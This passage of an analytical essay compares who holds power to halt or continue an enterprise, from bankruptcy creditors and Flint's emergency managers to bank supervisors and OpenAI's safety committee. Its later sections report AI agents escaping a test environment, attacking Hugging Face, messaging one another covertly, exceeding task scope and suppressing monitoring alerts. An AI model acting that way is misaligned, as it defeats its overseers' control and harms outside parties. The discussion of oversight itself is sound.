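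### What becomes of the premises

The value lost in a wrongful closure depends on whether someone else can use the firm's assets. *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy* (Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson, 2019) tracked about 129,000 shops, factories and offices of 28,000 American firms that filed for Chapter 11 between 1992 and 2005. Judges moved about 40% of these firms into Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells everything.

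Bernstein and colleagues also relied on the random assignment of judges. Suppose one judge converts 50 of every 100 cases to Chapter 7 and another converts 30. Because assignment is random, the two groups of firms should be alike at the start. If three fewer sites out of 100 are in use five years later under the first judge, the 20 extra conversions explain the three extra empty sites, a rate of 15 per 100 conversions. The estimate applies only to borderline firms, because both judges would treat the clearest cases the same way.

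With the real data, liquidated sites were 17.4% less likely to be occupied after five years. The figure was over 30% where few local businesses could use such a site, but where many could, Bernstein and colleagues found no difference in occupancy or in the number of people working there.

They also looked for signs that reorganization keeps bad firms going. If it did, forcing a firm to liquidate should free its premises for someone who would use them better, especially where new users are easy to find. They found no such effect, which counts against a strong bias toward continuing. Even with reorganization, the original firm was still running only 26% of the sites after five years, although 69% were in use.

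An empty building isn't always a waste. If a new shop has opened next door, the old one may be better left vacant. Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect in areas with few vacancies, where an empty site should be a greater waste, but they couldn't measure how productive each site was. They also studied only premises, and a firm's machines, patents and working relationships may be easier or harder to pass on than its premises.

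The method may also be flawed. Hüther and Kleiner (2022) studied American corporate filings from 2010 to 2020 and found that judges were not assigned randomly. When a hedge fund held unsecured debt, which usually recovers more in a reorganization, the firm was less likely to get a judge who often converted cases to Chapter 7. Bernstein and colleagues studied older cases, and *Financial Costs of Judicial Inexperience* reports evidence consistent with random assignment in more than 100,000 filings from 1993 to 2012, so the earlier results may be unaffected. But if Hüther and Kleiner are right, sophisticated creditors have sometimes influenced which judge gets a case.

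### Lenders who keep weak firms alive

Japanese banks in the 1990s had almost the opposite failing. In *Unnatural Selection* (2005), Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that between 1993 and 1999, Japanese firms in worse financial condition were more likely to get additional credit from their banks. This was especially true when a bank's reported capital was close to the legal minimum, and when the bank and the borrower had close corporate ties.

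A bank with little capital may keep a failing firm open because closing it would mean reporting a loss. Suppose a bank has lent 100 to a firm that would bring in 60 if it closed today and 50, on average, if it stayed open another year. The bank should close it. But the bank would then have to report a loss of 40, and if its capital is only 30 above the legal minimum, it would fall 10 short and be in trouble with its regulator. Instead, it can lend the firm another 5 to pay its interest and keep the original loan on its books at 100. A bank with plenty of capital could report the loss and still meet the minimum.

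A creditor whose claim far exceeds the value of the assets may also prefer to wait, and is often right to. In the Japanese case, the bank waits even though it expects to lose money by doing so.

Extra credit for a struggling firm can also be a sensible rescue, and Peek and Rosengren couldn't observe what each firm would have been worth if it had closed. But whether a rescue is sensible shouldn't depend on how close the bank is to its own capital limit, so the pattern across banks is fairly convincing.

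A bank's bias can therefore change direction without any change in the firm it controls. The bank may close a sound firm when it holds good collateral and its own finances are strong, and prop up a hopeless one when admitting the loss would expose the bank's own weakness. A safety body that had already approved one version of an AI model could similarly be reluctant to stop the next, because doing so might mean admitting that the earlier approval was a mistake.

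### Where creditors get the skill to run a firm

Banks rarely know how to run a plumbing supplier or a hotel, but they don't need to if they can hire a manager or find a buyer who does.

Appointing a receiver is the most direct way for a lender to hire the skill it lacks. A British receiver could keep the firm trading, finish its contracts and look for a buyer. This was expensive in the 1990s. Median direct costs were 19% of the money recovered at one of the three banks that Franks and Sussman studied, and 27% at another. The Royal Bank of Scotland, which wasn't one of the three, began making receivers compete for appointments. In its first 31 cases, costs averaged 14.5% of the money recovered. After allowing for the size of the firms, that was between a third and a half lower than at one of the three banks. So a lender could partly make up for its lack of skill by paying for help, and could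 lower the price by making receivers compete.

A lender can also keep the firm operating but change who runs it. It may refuse further credit unless the firm hires a chief restructuring officer, a temporary executive with experience of failing companies. The existing staff stay, so the firm keeps their knowledge of the business, and the lender gets a manager it trusts.

Franks and Sussman have some evidence on new managers in general, though not on restructuring officers. The share of firms that replaced a manager while in the rescue unit ranged from 5% at one bank to 22% at another. At the bank with the highest share, firms that replaced a manager were considerably less likely to end up insolvent, even after adjusting for the size of their bank debt. Better managers may have saved these firms, or the banks and owners may have bothered to find new managers only for firms that were worth saving.

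The last option is a going-concern sale, in which a buyer takes over a working business and supplies the know-how. These sales were common in receivership. In small samples from two British banks, receivers sold 44% of 27 firms and 64% of 20 firms as going concerns, counting each partial sale as half. Franks and Sussman compare these figures with Karin Thorburn's study of Sweden, where courts auctioned insolvent firms and 74% were sold as going concerns. She found that the Swedish system compared well with Chapter 11 on survival, costs and recoveries.

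But many of the Swedish buyers were the firms' own managers. Franks and Sussman report Per Strömberg's finding that such sales often came at the expense of junior creditors. Selling to the old managers solves the problem of know-how, because they understand the business best. But managers who expect to buy their firm back without its debts have less reason to fear losing control of it. American practice may differ, since Bernstein and colleagues found no sales back to the original owner in 100 randomly chosen bankruptcies.

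### Bias, effort and skill

These studies show who got the money and what became of the assets. None measures how poor a firm's prospects must be before a creditor closes it, which would settle the question of bias. On this evidence, lenders with control protect their own loans, sometimes at other creditors' expense, but this doesn't mean they usually close too many firms. If they did, more firms should have stayed open after the British reform, and that didn't happen. The wrongful liquidations that Antill found were concentrated in sales that creditors never voted on.

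The British reform is better evidence about skill, because the same professionals kept doing the work but for a different party. When the bank's own repayment depended on every pound recovered, receivers seem to have done about as well as administrators. The shortfall in other cases probably came from a lack of effort, which more training wouldn't have fixed.

Antill's results are harder to interpret. He calculates that a statistician advising the court could have greatly increased creditors' average recovery, using only data available at the start of each case. If he is right, the information needed for a better choice was available, but the people choosing may have misread it, or understood it and preferred a quick sale. He estimates the increase with the same model he uses to identify the mistakes, so the direction of the estimate is probably more reliable than its size.

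Creditors can hire people who know how to run a failed firm, because enough firms fail to support a profession that does this work. Even in a good year, 1997, Britain had about 15,500 corporate insolvencies. No comparable profession exists for frontier AI models, so a safety body that took control of one might face the Swedish creditors' problem of needing the people it had just removed from control.

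## What public bodies do when they take control

Officials who take over a failing city or school district have no loan to recover, so they lack a creditor's reason to close it. They may also have no experience running what they now control. Their decisions depend heavily on what their superiors ask of them and whose advice they trust, and in Flint, Michigan, both the demands and the advice were badly wrong.

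### A financial trigger and a city's water

In Michigan, a state review team examines a local government's finances and reports to the governor, who can then declare a financial emergency and appoint an emergency manager. According to *Learning from the Flint Water Crisis* (Jacobson, Boufides and colleagues, 2018), the manager replaces both the elected council and the chief administrator, stays for as long as the governor wishes, and has legal protection from liability. Twenty states had laws on local financial distress at the time, and Michigan's was unusual in how completely it removed power from elected officials. Michigan voters had repealed an earlier version of the law in 2012, but the state replaced it the same year (Groden, 2016, *Emergency Manager System Comes Under Fire After Flint Water Disaster*).

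The trigger concerned only money, but the manager received control of everything the city did, including its water supply.

Governor Rick Snyder declared an emergency in Flint in November 2011. He later appointed the Flint Water Advisory Task Force to investigate what followed, and Davis, Kolb and colleagues (2016) published its findings in *Final Report*. Some details below come from a court brief by plaintiffs suing state and city officials, so they are one side's account.

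- **March 2013.** The city council voted to join a new regional pipeline from Lake Huron, and the emergency manager and the state treasurer approved. Flint's contract with Detroit, which had supplied it with treated water for decades, would now end at least 18 months before anyone expected the pipeline to be ready. Detroit offered a short-term contract, but the manager declined it.

- **April 2014.** Flint began using river water. Its treatment plant had not been in full service since 1967, according to University of Iowa Libraries' *Background on the Flint Water Crisis*. The plant didn't add the chemicals that stop water from corroding lead pipes.

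- **October 2014.** Members of the governor's staff suggested returning to Detroit's water. The state took no action.

- **March 2015.** The council voted to do "all things necessary" to stop using the river. The manager refused to approve the vote and insisted that the water was safe.

- **April 2015.** The manager signed an emergency loan whose terms effectively ruled out a return to Detroit's water without the state's permission.

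- **September 2015.** Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local pediatrician, reported that the share of Flint children with elevated lead in their blood had nearly doubled since the switch. Researchers from Virginia Tech had already found high lead levels in tap water.

- **October 2015.** Flint went back to Detroit's water, but its damaged pipes continued to release lead.

In April 2015, the same month as the loan, the manager concluded that Flint's financial emergency was over, which meant the takeover had succeeded by the measure that triggered it.

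### Who could have stopped it

Davis and colleagues hold Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality primarily responsible for the contamination. The department misread the federal rules on lead and didn't require corrosion control. It also gave Flint's waterworks bad guidance and assured the governor's office that the water was safe. The federal Environmental Protection Agency could have overruled the department but hesitated. The emergency managers chose the river as the city's water source and then delayed the return to Detroit's water. Because the managers worked for the state, Davis and colleagues hold the state primarily accountable.

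Several other bodies kept the power to intervene. Jacobson and colleagues point out that even after the manager was appointed, the county health department could have issued an order to correct a danger to health. The county department argued that it lacked information. At the state health department, two employees separately analyzed children's blood tests in July 2015 and reached different conclusions. The head of the lead program decided there was no problem and didn't investigate further. The state department also turned down federal help with an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people can catch from contaminated water.

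### Cost-cutting or missing expertise

Members of the task force blamed the managers' mandate. Michigan Public's *Flint task force urges lawmakers to change emergency manager law* (2016) reports that Ken Sikkema, the task force's co-chair, told lawmakers the law focused on a city's finances and neglected public health and safety. Lawrence Reynolds, a Flint pediatrician on the task force, said in WEMU's *Michigan emergency manager law considered ineffective wake Flint water crisis* that the managers' main job was to cut spending. Jacobson and colleagues found that the law protected a city's capacity to provide essential health services but didn't require managers to weigh health against savings.

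The mandate is a good explanation for choosing the river over a short-term contract with Detroit. A manager who gets credit for savings but little blame for illness has the same bias as the developer in the earlier examples. Cost also helps explain why the state ignored the advice of October 2014, although Davis and colleagues put equal emphasis on the repeated assurances that the water was safe.

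The missing corrosion control is harder to explain this way. The river water damaged Flint's pipes so badly that they kept releasing lead after the city stopped using the river. A well-informed manager who cared only about the city's budget would have had good reason to treat the water, at least if he expected the city to pay for the damage. Davis and colleagues found that emergency managers often lack the expertise to run anything but a city's finances and don't get enough help with the rest. Flint's own waterworks staff were also unprepared to run the plant full-time.

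But the managers did have specialists to consult. The state's environmental regulator, which was supposed to understand drinking water, was wrong. A manager with no technical knowledge who deferred to the regulator would have made the same mistake, however conscientious they were. Davis and colleagues warn against relying almost entirely on a few staff in one or two departments, and that reliance seems to explain the failure better than a shortage of experts does.

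Residents' complaints about the water's color and smell were a second source of information, and the elected council could have acted on them. The council voted to leave the river, but Flint did not return to Detroit's water until seven months later. The takeover had taken power from the people most likely to hear that something was wrong, and the regulator was working to discredit those who said so. This probably explains the delay better than cost-cutting or the managers' lack of technical skill.

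Still, an elected council might have chosen the river too. Flint was in financial trouble before the managers arrived, and its council might have been unwilling or unable to pay for the safer option of staying on Detroit's water, as Genesee County did while waiting for the same pipeline.

The managers' short terms may also have mattered. Darnell Earley, who was in charge when Flint switched to the river, left in January 2015 after 15 months to run Detroit's public schools, according to Michigan Public (2015). Most of the evidence about lead became public eight months later. His successor, Jerry Ambrose, a former city finance director, said his main task was to return Flint to local control. Like the safety official in the earlier example, managers with such short terms can leave before the harm appears.

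Davis and colleagues suggest giving elected officials a say in key decisions, appointing an ombudsman, or letting people appeal a manager's decisions to another body. Jacobson and colleagues would replace the single manager with a financial expert, an expert in running local government and a local ombudsman. They would also forbid managers to make cost the primary factor in decisions that directly affect health. A financial expert working alone could formally comply with that rule without understanding the danger to health, so the other two members seem more important.

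People studied Flint because it ended in disaster, and emergency managers elsewhere may have saved money without causing similar harm. School takeovers provide a fairer sample because researchers can include those with unremarkable results.

### When states take over schools

By 2025, 35 states had laws allowing takeovers of school districts or individual schools, according to Ballotpedia's *State takeovers of K-12 public school districts*. A takeover moves authority from a locally elected board to the state, which usually aims to raise test scores or repair the district's finances.

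In *Evaluating Education Governance*, Schueler and Bleiberg (2022) tracked every state takeover of an American school district from the late 1980s to 2016. To measure the effect on learning, they used the 35 takeovers from the 2010–11 to the 2015–16 school year, as they explain in *Do state takeovers of school districts work*. They compared the change in math and reading scores in those districts with the change in districts that kept local control. If scores rose by three points in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero.

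A study of state takeovers of school districts found no evidence that they improved test scores on average, according to Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don't get a boost from state takeovers, study shows*. English scores generally fell in the first few years, then showed no effect in either direction by the fourth year. Math scores showed no clear effect. Replacing a school board may disrupt a district at first, and four years may be too short for any benefits to appear.

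Effects in individual districts varied widely around the average. Schueler and Bleiberg found that takeovers were least effective where students had been doing better beforehand, and least harmful in mostly Latino communities. The first result makes sense if a new decision-maker has less to add where the old one was doing a reasonable job. A state that takes over a district because of its bad accounts may also disrupt decent teaching. The *Q&A* from the School of Education and Human Development at UVA, Schueler's university, describes the successful takeovers as outliers.

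States choose districts that are in trouble, which weakens the comparison. If a district was likely to recover from an unusually bad year anyway, its takeover would look more effective than it was. If a district was in a long decline, a takeover that slowed the decline might look like a failure. Comparing similar districts in the same state reduces these problems but can't remove them.

The study also can't show whether the threat of a takeover makes elected boards work harder. Boards in the comparison districts face much the same threat, so any improvement it causes would appear in both groups and cancel out. A takeover policy could therefore be useful even if the takeovers themselves do nothing for students. Testing this would require comparing states with and without takeover laws, or boards before and after a law passed.

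These takeovers don't seem to have lacked money. Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler (2024) studied more than 100 of them in *How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019*. Annual spending rose by nearly $2,000 per pupil in the five years after a takeover, according to Education Week's *State Takeovers of School Districts Still Happen. New Research Questions Their Value* (2024). The state officials therefore acted differently from Flint's managers, who had taken over to save money. But majority-Black districts, the most frequent targets, rarely received more than a small share of the increase. The two studies cover different periods, so they don't show that the extra money was wasted.

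These results are also weak evidence about Houston, the largest district in Texas. The state announced its takeover there in March 2023, long after the last takeover in the study of test scores.

### The same bank under two supervisors

Takeovers usually happen when things are already going badly, but American bank supervision avoids this problem. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so neither supervisor systematically takes over when the bank is weaker.

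*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how strictly federal and state supervisors applied identical rules. An examination ends with a rating from 1, for the soundest banks, to 5. According to the 2013 version of the paper, which covers 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The gap was largest for the management part of the rating, where supervisors probably have the most discretion.

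Under federal supervisors, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal supervisors' turn, as banks tidied their accounts in preparation, so the ratings probably understate the difference in strictness between the supervisors.

Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that the states were too lenient, though a stricter supervisor isn't necessarily a better one. In states where the gap between the two supervisors was wider, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government money they had received during the financial crisis. A wider gap at an individual bank also predicted later trouble at that bank. The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the rotation, because lenient states may differ in other ways that affect their banks.

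Both motives and skill help explain the leniency. State supervisors were gentler when local unemployment was high, which suggests they worried that a crackdown would hurt the local economy. They were also gentler where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of working for them later. By contrast, concern for their next job seemed to affect the decisions of Leaver's electricity regulators. Like the state supervisors, a government agency that controls an important AI developer might go easy on the company because the local or national economy depends on it.

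Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the rotation is a useful division of labor, in which a strict supervisor might frighten banks into being honest with a gentler one, or the gentler one might do routine checks between the other's more thorough examinations. They argue that a sensible division of labor wouldn't have one supervisor reversing the other's downgrades. The state supervisors also became more lenient in bad times, when a thorough examination was most valuable. And sharing control with a lenient supervisor weakened the strict one, since banks got easier treatment under the rotation than when state and federal supervisors both examined them every time.

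Delay makes a bank's eventual failure more expensive. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal agency that insures deposits, takes control of a failed bank as receiver and has to find a buyer for the bank or its assets. Agarwal and colleagues found that the FDIC sold the assets of troubled banks at a larger discount in states with more lenient regulators. The outcome also depends heavily on finding a capable buyer. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, in the largest American bank failure, JPMorgan Chase agreed to take over its assets. Without that deal, the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund.

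A receiver can buy operating know-how only if someone who has it can afford to take part, and such a buyer may be hardest to find when the receiver needs one most. Suppose a failed bank's loans are worth 80 to a neighboring bank that knows the borrowers and 65 to a distant one that doesn't. If a local recession has left the neighbor short of capital too, it may be unable to bid. The receiver then sells to the distant bank and loses 15 through no fault of its own.

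### Measuring caution

Bank failures reveal when a supervisor should have stepped in but didn't, while the losses from an overly strict supervisor, such as good loans that banks refuse to make, are much harder to see. Drug approval is a useful comparison because an agency's standard of evidence is public and trials have known error rates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't receive control after a trigger. It has a standing veto, since companies need its approval before they can sell a new drug. But the same method could measure the caution of any recipient whose tests had known error rates.

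Drug regulators conventionally ask for a trial result so good that a useless drug would produce it at most 2.5% of the time. Loosening this standard lets in more useless drugs but keeps out fewer effective ones. Suppose 1,000 drugs go to trial, half of them work, and at the usual standard a trial detects an effective drug 80% of the time. For a deadly disease with no treatment, rejecting an effective drug might be five times as bad as approving a useless one. For a mild disease that already has a good treatment, approving a useless drug with side effects might be 20 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. In the table, the less serious error counts as a loss of 1.

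| Chance of approving a useless drug | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Loss, deadly disease | Loss, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 159 | 798 | 259 |
| 2.5% | 12.5 | 100 | 513 | 350 |
| 20% | 100 | 12.5 | 163 | 2,013 |

An agency that uses 2.5% for both diseases is too strict about the deadly one and too lenient about the mild one. There is no useful answer to whether it is too cautious overall, and replacing its staff with less cautious people would help patients with the deadly disease but harm those with the mild one.

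Critics can also run the calculation in reverse, from a standard to the ratio of harms that would justify it. On these assumptions, a standard of 2.5% is best only if approving a useless drug is about five times as bad as rejecting an effective one. Critics can then ask whether patients with a given disease would accept that ratio, without guessing at officials' motives. They could still disagree about the ratio, and the best standard would change if fewer of the drugs worked or the trials were larger.

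This method would be harder to apply to an AI safety body, because nobody can run hundreds of trials to learn how often a test misses a model that would cause a catastrophe. The FDA also makes this kind of decision regularly, so it can employ specialists and learn from its mistakes, while a body that receives control only after a rare trigger may be making its first such decision.

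## Company safety committees that can delay an AI release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets more practice than a body that acts only after a rare trigger. The company's leaders brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. It has used that power, so its record provides some evidence of whether directors can restrain the company they oversee.

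### What the committee can do

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of its board. The members were Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

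The committee's powers gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's original nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change, and in return OpenAI made commitments in documents that include the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who monitor the agreements, counts 20 concessions. These matter most for the committee:

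- It belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the company develops and deploys models.

- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release if necessary.

- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company's board meetings.

- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost.

- Within a year, a second director must also sit only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this condition too.

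Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But a company can more easily take back powers it granted in a blog post than powers it promised to two attorneys general. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

The committee has a contractual right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which actions count. Releasing a dangerous model surely does, but it's unclear whether restarting a test that went wrong would.

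### Directors who may consider only the mission

The agreements also require the company's own directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The committee's members owe their duty to the same mission.

Aghion and Bolton took the investor's interest in cash as given and asked when the investor should have control. The attorneys general instead tried to choose the preferences of the party receiving control by excluding one kind of gain.

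Suppose that, with the same stakes as before, half of the benefit of 1 is profit and half goes to the public. A director who ignores the profit but counts all of the harm has a stopping threshold of 0.5/100.5, or about 0.5%, compared with the unbiased 1%. Ignoring the profit biases the director slightly toward stopping, because profit is a real gain to somebody. The models this director would wrongly stop are worth less than 0.5 each on average, whereas the earlier developer, with a threshold of about 9%, would release some models at an average loss of about 8.

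Unlike the safety body that fears blame, directors who follow the rule still count everything the public gains from a release, so they have a reason to approve useful models.

Nobody can see what directors privately consider, though, and some of them have reasons to care about the company's income. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's own stake in the company at close to $200 billion. If a release raised the company's value by 1%, the nonprofit would gain about $2 billion for its charitable work. On a strict reading, the rule excludes that gain, but a director could sincerely believe that money for curing diseases serves the mission. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

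### Two formal delays

Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, he said, its members had delayed a model by asking questions or wanting more data before their final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

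So the committee can delay releases in practice, at least when the company complies. The testimony omits which models the committee delayed, for how long, and why. Two delays aren't evidence of excess caution, even if both models turned out to be harmless, because a short pause for testing can be worthwhile when harm is very unlikely.

The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that management didn't mind. If the committee delayed a release over management's objections, that would be much better evidence of its independence.

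The informal delays may be more revealing. When the developer knows more than the committee, an unbiased committee should refuse to finish its review without better data, as this one did. But if members often had to ask for data before a final review, their briefings were probably incomplete, or at least less thorough than they wanted.

Counting formal requests may also understate the committee's influence. In Hart's example, the creditor never had to intervene because the manager paid in full to avoid it. A company that expects the committee to object may likewise hold a model back before the committee asks it to.

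### Who decided on Astra and its successor

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made several major decisions about whether to stop or continue. In its public statements, OpenAI attributes these decisions to the company and says little about the committee.

| Decision | Who is known to have acted | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming cyber tests on 7 July, after agents crashed a server | The company | Unknown |
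| Slowing training in August | The company | Unknown |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra in September | The company, after a voluntary government review | Unknown |
| Halting training for 11 days after an incident on 20 September | The company | Unknown |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The company | Unknown |

Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate presumably approved GPT-6 Astra's release. The committee could have stopped it and evidently didn't, but no public record shows whether the committee voted, asked for changes or simply received a briefing.

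US officials also reviewed the model before its release. Altman confirmed the review and said it was voluntary, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The arrangement lets officials access a model for up to 30 days, but the White House hasn't published the details. A voluntary review gives the government information and perhaps some influence, but not the power to decide whether the model is released.

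GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a halt, and the company again seems to have made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the problem was the model's failure to stay within the scope of its tasks. The committee may have insisted on the halt, or management may have anticipated its objection. Management may also have decided alone, for instance because another incident would have been very damaging so soon after the attack on Hugging Face.

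OpenAI's staff can also stop research quickly. In November the company described a "control room" that can cut off further output from models used in research within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The control room helps the committee only if its members can give that order or quickly reach someone who can.

### What reached the committee before the Hugging Face attack

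In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before that. Not For Private Gain assembles this sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- **May.** A team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board. Nobody understood how much this mattered.

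- **27 June.** Staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

- **4 July.** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

- **Mid-July.** About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

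The company's systems for monitoring the agents' written reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. By any reasonable standard, the decision on 7 July should have been to halt rather than resume, but it isn't clear that the committee was responsible for the mistake. Not For Private Gain says it doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

The power to delay releases cannot prevent harm that a model causes before release, even if a committee judges every release perfectly. OpenAI was still testing the model that harmed Hugging Face. The 2025 agreements also cover model development, so the committee might have had the authority to intervene in June. To use that authority, its members would have needed to hear about a technical problem that the staff closest to it considered minor.

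The committee's members serve part-time. In 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Not For Private Gain, a report Calvin later co-wrote, found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although the nonprofit has hired people to make grants.

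Testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, supports the same conclusion. When asked in *Musk v. Altman* whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't and described it as a grantmaking organization. He said the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. A committee needs someone who can judge the quality of the company's research, even if it does no research itself.

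Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's restructuring and still calls it a major loss for the public, so it is not a neutral observer. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Calvin as part of its defense against Musk. However, the group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. The group also credits the committee with the delays it requested, and rates OpenAI as compliant, or presumably compliant, on most of the commitments that concern formal powers. It mainly doubts whether anyone can use those powers well.

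OpenAI's account is more favorable. In 2024, it said the committee would have regular contact with its safety and security teams and receive briefings from management. After the attack, which it called a "warning shot", it said the committee would oversee the investigation. It also promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These responses are sensible, but they don't show what the committee knew before the attack.

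California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had signed the 2025 agreement, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the company and the nonprofit as defendants and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the state's claims. But if the figure is roughly right, five part-time directors could hardly have looked into each case themselves and would have depended on someone at the company to tell them which were serious.

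Management's information may also be unreliable. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even if a committee demands every report management has, it can still miss incidents that the monitoring didn't record.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

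His appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, seems to meet the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Kolter was the only one when Not For Private Gain wrote its report. If the other three original members have stayed, directors who sit on both boards still hold three of the committee's five votes.

Christiano also adds technical knowledge. Kolter was the only AI researcher among the four original members, so the committee had relied heavily on him to judge whether the company's evidence was convincing.

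Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

This is a belief about the facts, so it doesn't show that he has a low stopping threshold. If his threshold is unbiased, good evidence that a model's risk was low enough could change his mind. By Che and Kartik's argument, this honest disagreement should give OpenAI more reason to look for evidence.

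OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks after he announced that he was joining. Nothing public shows that he influenced the decision, and OpenAI had found plenty of other reasons for caution that summer.

A single expert still depends on what others tell him. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, who then wrote to the committee and two other groups. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside evaluators, during the Hugging Face investigation. The three deny leaking information to the press and say they stayed within the norms of their jobs, but the letter gives only their side of the dispute.

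Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the reported fear would hurt the committee more than management, because management can order tests and read internal messages. The committee's main check on a management briefing is a safety researcher who is willing to contradict it. OpenAI's outside evaluators could eventually provide another check if their findings reach the committee before it decides.

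### The board that removed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors once tried to use a much larger power than delaying a release. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board, which then had full control of the company, removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

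Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, placed the emphasis elsewhere in March 2024. It found that the board removed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. It also found that the board acted without a full inquiry and did not expect to destabilize the company. The episode is therefore not a clear example of a safety halt. Both accounts agree that the directors distrusted what their chief executive told them, and both show them acting with serious gaps in what they knew.

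The board was also weak in the same way as the creditor in Hart and Moore's model, where the entrepreneur can leave and take her skill with her. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and another company was ready to hire them. The board still had the formal right to choose the chief executive, but using it against the employees' wishes would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with few staff.

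Removing a chief executive does too much damage to be a good defense against moderate risks. If it does 20 units of damage and reliably prevents a harm of 100, it is worthwhile only when the chance of that harm exceeds 20%, compared with about 0.1% for the short pause in the earlier example. The committee's narrower power to delay a release may be more useful in practice, since few engineers would resign over a two-week delay. It would be less useful if the company refused to comply, because the nonprofit would then have to resort to removing directors and might end up in the same position as in 2023.

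### Anthropic's trust

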